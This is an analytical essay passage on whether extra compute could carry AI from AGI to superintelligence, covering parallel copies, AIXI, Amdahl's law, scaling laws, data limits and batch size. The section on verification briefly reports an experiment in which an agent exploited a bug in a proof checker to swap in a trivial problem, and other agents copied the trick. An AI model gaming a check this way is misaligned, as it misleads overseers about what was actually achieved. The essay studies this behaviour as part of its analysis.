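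More compute leads most directly to collective superintelligence, because more chips can run more copies of a model. It also increases speed, but only up to a point. Engineers can spread one model across several chips to make it run faster, but the chips then spend more time exchanging data, and the model still has to generate each token before it can start the next. It is doubtful that more compute would improve the quality of intelligence in the same way, since no copy is more intelligent than the original. A larger training run might produce new kinds of ability, but only experiments can show whether it does.

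Bostrom argues that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually create the others. For example, a million fast AGI systems might do the research that leads to a quality superintelligence. This is plausible, but it would depend on better algorithms as well as more compute.

### How many copies a training cluster could run

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, and generating each token takes about 2N. A cluster that runs the finished model for as long as it took to train it can therefore generate about 6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens, or three times as many as the model was trained on, regardless of the number of parameters.

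The example model has 10 trillion training tokens. The same 10,000 chips running for the same 17 days could generate about 30 trillion tokens, enough for two million simultaneous streams at 10 tokens a second, which is faster than ordinary speech.

Suppose the model is an AGI and each stream does an hour of human work in an hour. Two million streams running day and night for 17 days would do more than 400,000 person-years of work, at 2,000 hours per year. The 20,000 experts in the definition of ASI would do 200,000 person-years of work in a decade. The cluster would match their hours in just over eight days, although an hour of work at the median human level is worth less than an hour of an expert's work.

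This is an upper bound, mainly because of memory. A chip serving many streams at once can use each fetch of the parameters for all of them, but it must also store a record of the text in each stream. Two million streams on 10,000 chips is 200 per chip. In a plain transformer with the example's 83 layers and width of 10,000, the record takes about 3 megabytes per token, so 200 streams of 10,000 tokens each would need more than 6,000 gigabytes per chip, and an H100 has 80. Newer designs make the record many times smaller, but memory and the connections between chips still limit the number of streams. Longer texts also need compute that the 2N rule leaves out, and copies that work together use some of their tokens for messages to one another.

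In September 2026, 10,000 OpenAI agents solved a famous open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* gives OpenAI's figures as 88 hours to the solution and 130 billion output tokens. The example cluster's theoretical output is about 230 times as large. Even at 1% of that rate, it would generate twice as many tokens as OpenAI's agents did, though OpenAI's model may well be larger and need more compute per token. The supply of copies therefore seems sufficient, but it is much less clear that their combined work would produce superintelligence.

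### Brute-force search and the ideal agent

Adding compute alone to a naive search fails on almost every problem of practical interest. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead takes about 35 times as much compute, and ten times as much compute adds only about two-thirds of a move. A classic shortcut, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice, can at best double the depth of the search with the same compute. A program that looks ten moves ahead would need almost 3 × 10¹⁵ times as much compute to double its depth without the shortcut.

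Genewein and colleagues accept this objection. Strong chess programs examine a tiny fraction of the possibilities because they have good judgement about which moves deserve attention. But compute can also help produce that judgement. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It searched for good moves, trained its network to predict what the search had found, and searched again with the better network. More compute made it better than the best human players without any change to its algorithm.

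This reply is convincing only for problems in which a computer can score every attempt, and even on those, AlphaZero's progress eventually levelled off. Genewein and colleagues expect returns to compute to diminish under any practical method until someone finds a better one. They also think that letting today's models reason for longer soon stops helping and would not take an AGI to ASI. They therefore do not expect compute to be enough in practice for a single system whose algorithms stay fixed.

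It does expect compute to be sufficient in theory, because of an ideal agent called AIXI. Marcus Hutter, one of the study's co-authors, devised AIXI as a mathematical description of the best possible general agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes. It gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of length, and updates the weights as it observes more. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward across all the programs. Hutter and Shane Legg, another co-author, built a measure of intelligence on the same idea:

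intelligence of agent π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

No computer can run AIXI, but some computable approximations are certain to improve with more compute. A fixed algorithm could therefore go from AGI to ASI and beyond on compute alone, if the supply were unlimited. But a brute-force approximation does twice as much work for each extra bit of program length, because there are 2^L programs of length L bits. Ten years of tenfold annual growth in compute would let it search programs only about 33 bits longer, or roughly four typed characters.

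Genewein and colleagues reply that practical systems can approximate the ideal with far less compute. In their view, pretraining a large network on varied data is a rough substitute for AIXI's method of prediction, and developers can then add planning. They take this as some reason to think that present methods have no built-in limit, but call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". That caution seems right, because the theory makes it more plausible that a path exists but doesn't show whether it would take a thousand times more compute or more than the world could ever supply.

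### Work that copies can and cannot divide

The remaining case that compute alone is enough depends mostly on collectives of AI systems. Even if individual systems stall near human level, a company could run millions or billions of them, each working much faster than a person. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to see how such a collective could fall short of superintelligence.

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, sets a limit on what numbers can achieve. If a share p of a job can run in parallel and the rest must happen in sequence, then s workers finish it faster than one worker by this factor:

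speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 95% of the job can be done in parallel, the speed-up can never exceed 20 times, however many workers are added, and if only half can, the limit is 2 times.

Human organisations face the same limit, but running far more copies than an organisation has people would still add little. Suppose that 99% of a research problem is parallel. A group of 20,000 people solves it about 99.5 times as fast as one person would. Two million copies working at human speed solve it about 100 times as fast, so having a hundred times as many workers saves only half a per cent of the time. An ASI should be about ten times faster than the group. The same chips could instead run 200,000 copies at ten times human speed, which would meet that standard. On problems of this kind, the speed of each copy matters far more than the number of copies, but it is harder to increase with extra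 chips.

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size, but a larger group can take on a larger job, such as testing thousands of possible drugs where a small team would test ten. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies this idea to AI agents, concludes that extra agents help with routine work but not with novel work, because a person still has to do the novel thinking. AGI systems could do much of that thinking, so this bottleneck would probably ease. But steps that depend on earlier results would still have to wait for them.

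Small experiments fit Amdahl's law fairly well. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one to five agents on sets of 20 programming tasks. When about 90% of the work was parallel, the typical speed-up was 2.19, below the law's limit of about 3.6 for a team of five. When most tasks depended on one another, teams gained almost nothing. These agents were assigned their tasks in advance. Agents that chose their own tasks also made conflicting edits and had to put effort into communication.

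A group of agents can finish a task sooner without doing anything that a single agent could not. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to work as a small company, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model. On a test of difficult mathematical proofs, the company scored 39.0% and a single agent 23.8%. The company did better on 12 of 16 benchmarks, with a mean gain of 3.6 percentage points, but did not help with coding. A single agent allowed as many tokens as the whole company recovered about four-fifths of the gain but took about three times as long, so most of the benefit came from the extra tokens and the company's main advantage was speed.

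Two other models, which had not had this training, did worse as a company than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. So models that can do the work alone can't necessarily do it as well in a team. An AGI might already be good at teamwork, since most people are reasonably good at it, but if not, its developers would have to change the model before extra copies were much use. Nobody knows how the results would change with two million agents instead of nine.

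Genewein and colleagues reply that AI collectives could coordinate better than human ones. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so the organisation would need fewer layers of management. They leave open whether near-identical copies can gain as much from cooperation as people with different skills do. Their reply is convincing for large problems that can be divided into parts with easily checked results, such as many in mathematics. But ASI has to be superhuman at virtually all tasks, so the argument from copying is incomplete.

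### The abstraction barrier

Running more copies of a model helps little if they all lack the same idea. Alexander Lerchner, another of the study's co-authors, hypothesizes that models face an "abstraction barrier". Today's models learn mainly from text and other products of human thought, so they inherit concepts such as force and causality that people took centuries to work out. They may combine these concepts very well but still be unable to form new ones from raw observation. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a modern model trained on the usual quantity of text, but with only the science known before Newton, could reason its way to general relativity.

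That is probably true, but the test sets a very high standard. No individual before Newton came close, and humanity needed more than two centuries of further mathematics and observation. A model could fail the test and still form new concepts as often as a talented scientist does.

Lerchner's argument for the barrier is also open to question. He holds that computation cannot discover new basic concepts unless an agent with experiences connects symbols to physical reality. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a defence of his view, explains that he is mainly arguing against the idea that AI systems could be conscious. But a system without experiences might still find a pattern nobody had noticed and use it to make better predictions, which is all ASI requires.

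AlphaZero seems to have produced new chess concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) recounts how researchers identified concepts in its play that human players lacked and taught them to four top grandmasters. This counts against the claim that computation can never produce a new concept, but it is weaker evidence about language models, because AlphaZero learned from its own games rather than human ones. The Navier–Stokes solution is more consistent with that claim, since the agents used an approach that two mathematicians had originally developed, according to Scientific American. OpenAI's much larger set of mathematical results from October 2026 offers a broader test.

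Genewein and colleagues suggest that even if the barrier is real, collectives might reach ASI while each member stays within human concepts. This depends on whether new concepts are impossible for a model or only rare. If one copy has a one-in-a-million chance of forming the right concept in a year, there is about an 86% chance that at least one of two million independent copies will form it that year. If the chance for each copy is zero, adding copies will not help.

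They also suggest that systems could learn new concepts by interacting with the world, through reinforcement learning or a new paradigm. That would address the barrier directly, but it may require new methods as well as more chips. Progress would also depend on how quickly physical experiments can be run.

### Telling good answers from bad ones

Search, training and teamwork all need a way to tell a better answer from a worse one. More compute can make a flawed test less reliable, because a system that tries harder to pass it is more likely to find the flaws. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, although some objected and tried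 to alert the organisers.

Once AI systems exceed human ability, people will often be unable to check their answers. Genewein and colleagues have a weaker reply to this bottleneck than to any other. AI systems could write harder tests or help human judges, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows a practical way to measure general superhuman ability.

Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, go further and argue that several of the study's bottlenecks have one cause, a shortage of information that an agent can verify against the real world. They write that compute can amplify such information but cannot supply it. In their example, an agent that buys goods in six steps, each with a 90% chance of success, completes the purchase only 53% of the time.

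Extra compute could fix much of this if the agent could recognise a failed step. If it could retry each failed step once, and failures were independent, each step would succeed 99% of the time and the whole purchase 94%. Without a reliable check, the agent would not know when to retry. Ding and Wang, who work for Alibaba, recommend commercial marketplaces as a source of verified information. That suits their employer, but the agent would need a reliable check whether or not marketplaces provided it.

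## Pretraining experiments that measure the effect of compute

Theory does not settle how much a model improves with more compute, but researchers have measured this directly for pretraining. They vary the compute, keep the method the same and record the loss. Because the method stays fixed, these experiments come closer than most other evidence to isolating the effect of compute.

### How a scaling-law experiment works

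A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 14%, the loss is about 2. At 37% it is about 1, and at 100% it is 0. Researchers average the loss over a large sample of text that the model did not see in training.

The largest training runs cost about $500 million in compute alone, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Because a developer can't afford to train ten versions at that size and keep the best, it trains a "ladder" of much smaller models with the same design and mix of text, fits a formula to their losses, and uses the formula to predict the loss of the large model. The strictest test of the prediction is to then train the large model and compare its actual loss.

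The formula is usually some form of power law. In the simplest form, multiplying compute by ten always multiplies the loss by the same fraction. This relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, which is convenient to extend but easy to extend too far.

### The power laws of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, did the study that made these curves famous. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their training sets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When they divided the compute as well as they could between model size and training, the loss followed this law:

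L = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.050

C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as how the software splits text into tokens. The law held across eight orders of magnitude of compute.

With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A thousand times the compute cuts it by about 29%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million. Returns to compute therefore diminish steadily, as Kaplan and colleagues pointed out, though a small cut in loss might still bring a large gain in ability.

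Kaplan and colleagues changed the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. The basic design of the network mattered more. LSTMs, an older design, did as well as transformers on the first tokens of a passage but worse on later ones, where a model has to use what came much earlier. Each design thus has its own curve relating compute to loss, and a developer can lower the loss by switching to a better design as well as by adding compute.

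Kaplan and colleagues also calculated where their scaling law would have to fail. They recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models and very little into more text. At roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, the predicted loss fell below the lowest loss that so little text would allow. They thought this figure could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. The largest training runs have probably since passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to figures from Bengio and colleagues, but these runs were not a fair test of the prediction because developers had changed how they divided compute between model size and text.

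### Chinchilla and the balance between size and text

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a DeepMind study, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) revised earlier guidance on how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 each.

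They traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far the software adjusts the parameters at each step. Developers normally lower it gradually over a run so that the model settles. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and measured losses partway through, when the learning rate was still high. Those losses were worse than a run planned to end at that point would have achieved, which distorted the comparison between model size and amount of training text. Many of their models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

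To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the subjects and worse in four. Because it was smaller, it also cost much less to run. This was only one comparison at large scale, and Chinchilla was trained with a slightly better algorithm, but the result was strong enough to change how developers worked.

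The study also fitted a formula that separates the causes of the loss:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes E as what no model could learn, the second term as what the model was too small to learn, and the third as what it could not learn from limited data. E exists because text is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect model could not always predict whether a writer would choose "big" or "large".

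The original constants in this formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph and found that the formula fitted them poorly. One of the lead researchers on the original study confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too early, and the published constants had also lost accuracy through rounding. The stated margin of error was so narrow that it would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify. The corrected formula is:

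L = 1.817 + 482 ÷ N^0.348 + 2,085 ÷ D^0.366

The corrected fit implies about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio used to train Chinchilla, whereas the faulty constants implied about 70. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later checked the same graph and reached a similar conclusion. The finding that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion still holds, but its margin of error should be more than forty times as wide as originally stated.

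The corrected formula gives these losses when size and text grow equally from Chinchilla's starting point:

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Part above the floor E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| 10 | 220 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.104 |
| 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.069 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.863 | 0.046 |

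Under the newer scaling law, a thousandfold increase in compute lowers the total loss by less than 6%, compared with 29% under the 2020 law. The 2020 law included no minimum loss, and the small models it was based on were far above one. For a model as large as Chinchilla, more than nine-tenths of the loss comes from the unpredictability of the text itself. Returns look much better when measured by the loss that training can still remove, which falls by about a third for every tenfold increase in compute and by 71% for a thousandfold increase.

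But nobody knows exactly where the floor is. Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03, about two-thirds of the removable part of the loss in the last row of the table. So the experiments can't show whether a model of that size would be close to perfect prediction or still some way off.

Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher also gives an early measurement of how much a better training method is worth in compute. By the corrected formula, a model with a better balance between size and training data could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute, so improving the balance was worth about as much as doubling compute. Finding that balance took more than 400 training runs, so the improvement also depended partly on compute.

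Developers now often depart from the 20-to-1 ratio on purpose. The example model used earlier, with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, has 100 tokens per parameter. A balanced model trained with the same compute would have about 220 billion parameters and a predicted loss only 0.3% lower, but it would need more than twice as much compute to generate each token. FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a description of an openly released family of models from 2026, says that a smaller model trained for longer may be the better choice if many people will use it.

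### Predicting a model before training it

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known demonstration that such curves can predict a frontier model's loss. It reports that OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company used this curve to predict the model's final loss on a private collection of computer code, and the prediction was very accurate.

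OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. OpenAI registered the predictions before GPT-4's training ended, and they were accurate for most groups of problems, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. This result is impressive because the predictions were about a useful skill and not only loss.

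The selection of problems weakens this result. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and its method needs problems that even small models solve occasionally. The method could therefore forecast how an existing ability would improve, but not the arrival of an ability that small models lacked altogether. A test called Hindsight Neglect shows how a trend can mislead. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones until GPT-4, which did well.

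Even when a fitted curve predicts correctly, the same data may also have allowed other predictions. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula in the standard way to four published series of models trained at increasing scale, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. They then searched for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the resulting curves gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146.

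Part of this disagreement came from poor fitting by the standard procedure, whose error was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. But better fitting does not always remove the problem. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit but differed by a factor of about 75.

The Delphi models came with an account titled *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*, according to FriendliAI's page. One curve may predict correctly even if others that fitted the small models equally well would have been wrong. The difference between curves matters a lot for long-range forecasts. If physical compute grows 3.75-fold a year, a factor of 14 in compute equals two years of growth, and a factor of 146 equals nearly four. These factors reflect only the uncertainty about loss.

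### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that a smooth fall in loss could hide large changes in what models can do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not have predicted it. If important abilities arrive this way, more compute could bring large and useful surprises, but a developer could not count on any particular one.

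Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the test. Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit answer and gives a point only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% accuracy per digit it will succeed 11% of the time, and at 95% it will succeed 60% of the time. The underlying skill improves smoothly, but the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

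This is a good explanation of why some jumps look so sudden, and researchers can address the problem by measuring accuracy on individual digits as well as whole answers. The jump still matters to anyone who needs correct answers, because the model is useless to them at the start and quite useful by the end. Many valuable jobs resemble the ten-digit answer in that one bad step spoils the result, so steady progress from compute could still produce abrupt changes in what AI is good for.

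The explanation does not cover every case either. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, accept that a different metric sometimes removes the jump, but cite other work in which jumps remained. Some jumps also have little to do with scale. Bengio and colleagues describe how the same models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

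### From lower loss to better scores

Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how scores changed as loss fell. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, rose and fell, got worse, or jumped suddenly.

Whether scores improved steadily depended partly on the experimental setup. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores rose and fell in one set of models but improved steadily in another, where details such as the number of answer options were different. On a test of yes-or-no questions, one set of models showed no trend because their losses were too similar. Some of the irregularity therefore comes from using small models and narrow ranges, and may affect frontier developers less.

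Apple researchers got a much tidier result by controlling more of the conditions. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They skipped the loss and predicted accuracy, Q, directly from compute:

−log Q = A ÷ C^α

Suppose that for some task, ten times the compute halves −log Q. A model's score would then rise from 5% to 22%, and three more tenfold increases would raise it to 47%, 69% and 83%. The score rises quickly in the middle and slowly near the top. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict scores on 12 benchmarks for runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on school mathematics problems.

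That is good evidence that compute alone can raise scores on familiar tests, and that developers can plan for the gains. But a factor of 6.7 is small, equal to about a year and a half of growth in the largest training runs at a rate of fourfold a year. For these predictions, Krajewski and colleagues also held constant the mix of text and the ratio of tokens to parameters, which no company does from one model to the next.

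Training data may explain much of the difference between the tidy and untidy results. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this research, reports that models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities if they learned from the same text, even when their size and design differ. However, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work in which models with nearly identical losses differed substantially on tasks. Comparing average losses can also be misleading once developers change the text, for example by adding more mathematics. Some progress then comes from choosing better data rather than from more compute or a better algorithm.

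Average loss is also an imprecise measure of the abilities that matter most for AGI. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models for *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* and argue that averages produce clean trends by hiding differences between kinds of text. If one token in a thousand required a hard step of reasoning, and a new model reduced its loss on those tokens from 5 to 1, this large improvement in reasoning would lower the average loss by only 0.004. For comparison, the total difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla was about 0.026 by the corrected Chinchilla formula.

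*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces a further difficulty with multiple-choice tests to the probability that models give the wrong answers. A small model might give the right option a probability of 2% and the best wrong option 1%, and get the point. A larger model might give them 30% and 35%, and lose the point even though it gives the right option a much higher probability than the small model did.

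Writing in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues accept that the link between scale and performance has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but they call scaling laws empirical regularities that may break down outside the range observed so far. They also conclude that researchers cannot reliably predict when a specific capability will appear. The disagreement among equally good curves, published eight months later, is a further reason for caution.

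### When the text runs out

Every row of the table above assumes that the developer can find enough new text. Bengio and colleagues put the stock of high-quality text on the public internet at about 10 trillion tokens and report that the largest training sets are approaching this limit. Training sets have been growing by about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, a developer that used half of the stock one year would need more than all of it the next. The estimate of the stock depends on what counts as high quality, so it gives only an order of magnitude and can't be used to predict exactly when developers will run out.

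The Chinchilla rule turns this into a limit on compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10 trillion tokens suit a model of 500 billion parameters, which takes 6 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The largest runs have probably used more than three times that already, which is possible because developers use other kinds of data and spend part of the compute on later stages of training. But a pretraining run that followed the rule with a thousand times the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run would need nearly 600 trillion tokens, about 60 times the estimated stock.

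If the text stays the same, a larger model helps only up to a point. In the corrected formula, 10 trillion tokens leave 0.037 of removable loss that no increase in model size can eliminate. Real training can turn out worse than the formula predicts. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models of 300 million parameters on only 200 million tokens, and found that with repeated passes over the same text, the loss fell at first but later rose. The models had started to memorise the text instead of learning patterns that apply to new text.

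Repeating training text a moderate number of times does help. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises a 2023 study that found almost no harm from going through the same text four times. Useful gains continued to about 16 passes and ended at 40. If four passes are nearly as good as four times as much text, a developer could use about 16 times as much compute before running short of text, because compute grows with the square of the data when model size and data grow in proportion. If compute grows fourfold a year, that allows two more years of growth.

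Better training methods can get more out of the same text. The researchers who trained the 300-million-parameter models prevented the rise in loss by restraining the parameters about 30 times more strongly than usual. They also combined the predictions of several separately trained models. With both methods, they matched their baseline's result using about a fifth as much text. The experiments were tiny by frontier standards, but they show how a developer with plenty of chips and little text can still make progress. The developer needs new methods, because more of the old training would have made the models worse.

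A company can also use compute to make more data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) considers paraphrasing existing text and distillation (training one model on another's output), as well as repeating data. It distinguishes "compute-bound", "data-bound" and "model-bound" regimes by what limits progress. Paraphrasing can help a model learn the facts in a document more thoroughly, but it can't supply facts that the document lacks.

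Synthetic data is most promising in mathematics and programming, where a developer can keep only the solutions that pass an automatic check. Bengio and colleagues say that some recent models have learned from millions of such examples. These are used mostly in the later, reinforcement learning stage of training. They warn of "model collapse", in which errors accumulate as each model learns from the output of the last, in subjects where checking is hard, such as strategy or choosing scientific hypotheses.

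Images and video offer far more data than text. Bengio and colleagues estimate that video alone could supply 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ tokens, at least a hundred times the stock of good text. But a frame of video usually contains less meaning than a paragraph, so developers would need better ways to learn from it. If AI-generated data overcomes the data limit, as Genewein and colleagues think it may, compute will matter even more, because it will be used to generate much of the data as well as to train on it. If checked data remains scarce outside mathematics and programming, extra compute will help much less with the other abilities that superintelligence requires.

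### No mark for AGI on the curve

If the corrected Chinchilla formula were exactly right and text were unlimited, a developer could calculate that a model trained with a thousand times Chinchilla's compute would have a loss of 1.863. But nobody knows whether a model with that loss would fall short of AGI, reach it, or go well beyond it. The definitions of AGI and ASI concern tasks, and researchers have linked compute to task scores only over limited ranges and for existing tests.

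The floor of the curve doesn't mark human level either. A perfect predictor of text would sometimes need more ability than the writer had. Scientists learn their results by running an experiment, but a model that predicts those results from the paper's introduction has to work them out. A model might therefore become superhuman at many things well before it reached the floor. It might also come very close to the floor and still be poor at work that people seldom write down, such as managing a laboratory for several years.

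Benchmark scores have a maximum, just as loss has a minimum, so Krajewski and colleagues' formula approaches 100% by design. A model that scores 100% might be as good as the people who wrote the questions or a thousand times better, and its score would be the same. The standard for ASI, a group of 20,000 experts working for ten years, has no position on either the loss scale or the benchmark scale. Estimating the compute needed for superintelligence from a scaling law therefore requires a conversion from loss to ability that no pretraining experiment has supplied.

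## Whether more hardware makes training faster

Scaling-law experiments measure how much computation a training run uses, not how long it takes. A company with ten times as many chips could finish the same run sooner, or complete a run that uses ten times as much computation in the same time. The example run of 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 17 days on 10,000 chips. With 100,000 chips it would ideally take less than two days, but it could take longer because each training step starts from the result of the last, so the steps can't run at the same time.

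Whether extra chips shorten training runs or only permit larger ones affects how quickly a company could move beyond AGI. Shorter runs would let it train several generations of models in the time that one takes today. If the runs only get larger, each generation will still take months.

### Batches and the critical batch size

Training software processes a batch of text, often millions of tokens, and averages the changes that the backward pass computes for each example before adjusting the parameters once. The average is called the gradient, and each adjustment is one step. In data parallelism, many copies of the model process different parts of the batch at the same time, so a larger batch can be split across more chips.

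A larger batch helps because its average is more accurate, much as a larger opinion poll is. Going from ten people to a thousand improves a poll a great deal, but going from one million to two million hardly matters. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, a study from OpenAI, turned this idea into a formula:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

A training run takes S steps and processes E examples to reach a chosen level of performance. S_min is the fewest steps that could reach that level, which would take an enormous batch. E_min is the fewest examples that could reach it, which would take a very small batch and a great many steps. The critical batch size is E_min ÷ S_min.

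The batch size of any run is E ÷ S. If this equals E_min ÷ S_min, then E/E_min equals S/S_min, and the two brackets in the formula are equal. Their product is 1, so each must be 1. A run at the critical batch size therefore takes twice the minimum number of steps and processes twice the minimum amount of data. The formula gives these values for other batch sizes:

| Batch size, relative to critical | Steps, relative to minimum | Data, relative to minimum |
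|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

Suppose each chip handles a fixed number of examples per batch, so that a batch ten times as large needs ten times as many chips. Increasing the batch from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size makes the run 5.5 times as fast and uses 82% more compute. The next tenfold increase shortens the run by only 45% and uses 5.5 times as much compute. It also needs 5.5 times as much text, which is a serious problem when good text is running out.

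McCandlish and colleagues found that the critical batch size varies between tasks, from about 20 images for a small network that compresses pictures of house numbers to at least 10 million observations for agents playing five-against-five matches of the video game Dota 2. It also tended to rise tenfold or more during a training run. Early on, almost any example shows how to improve the model, but the errors that remain later are subtler and take more examples to find.

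### How the critical batch size grows

A larger run can use more chips efficiently only if its critical batch size is also larger. Kaplan and colleagues linked the critical batch size to the loss, but newer experiments link it to the amount of training text. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For a fixed model size, the critical batch size rose with the amount of text, but it stayed almost the same when only the model size increased.

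Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (*Power Lines*, 2025) found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens. Their exponent nearly matched that of Zhang and colleagues, although the two groups used different designs, data and definitions. Under this rule, training on a hundred times as much text allows a batch ten times as large, but the run still needs ten times as many steps.

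*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is less encouraging. Merrill and colleagues took saved copies of two models from different points in training, continued each for 2 billion tokens with different batch sizes, and looked for the critical batch size, the largest that did not make the loss worse. It started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 17 million tokens. If it stays level in longer runs, training on a hundred times as much text would take nearly a hundred times as many steps. They measured the critical size at single points in training, while the square-root rule describes whole runs, and they leave open whether the two results are consistent.

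Their measurements did suggest a way to save time. They started training a model with 1 billion parameters on a small batch and doubled the batch size twice during the run. This took 43% fewer steps than the original run and ended with a slightly lower loss.

Better algorithms can raise the limit on how many chips can usefully work on one run. The optimiser is the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the parameters, and most developers have used one called AdamW. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), a study from Nvidia, compared AdamW with two newer optimisers on models of up to 72 billion parameters, of which 8 billion were active for each token. Models trained with the newer optimisers kept their quality with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while those trained with AdamW got worse.

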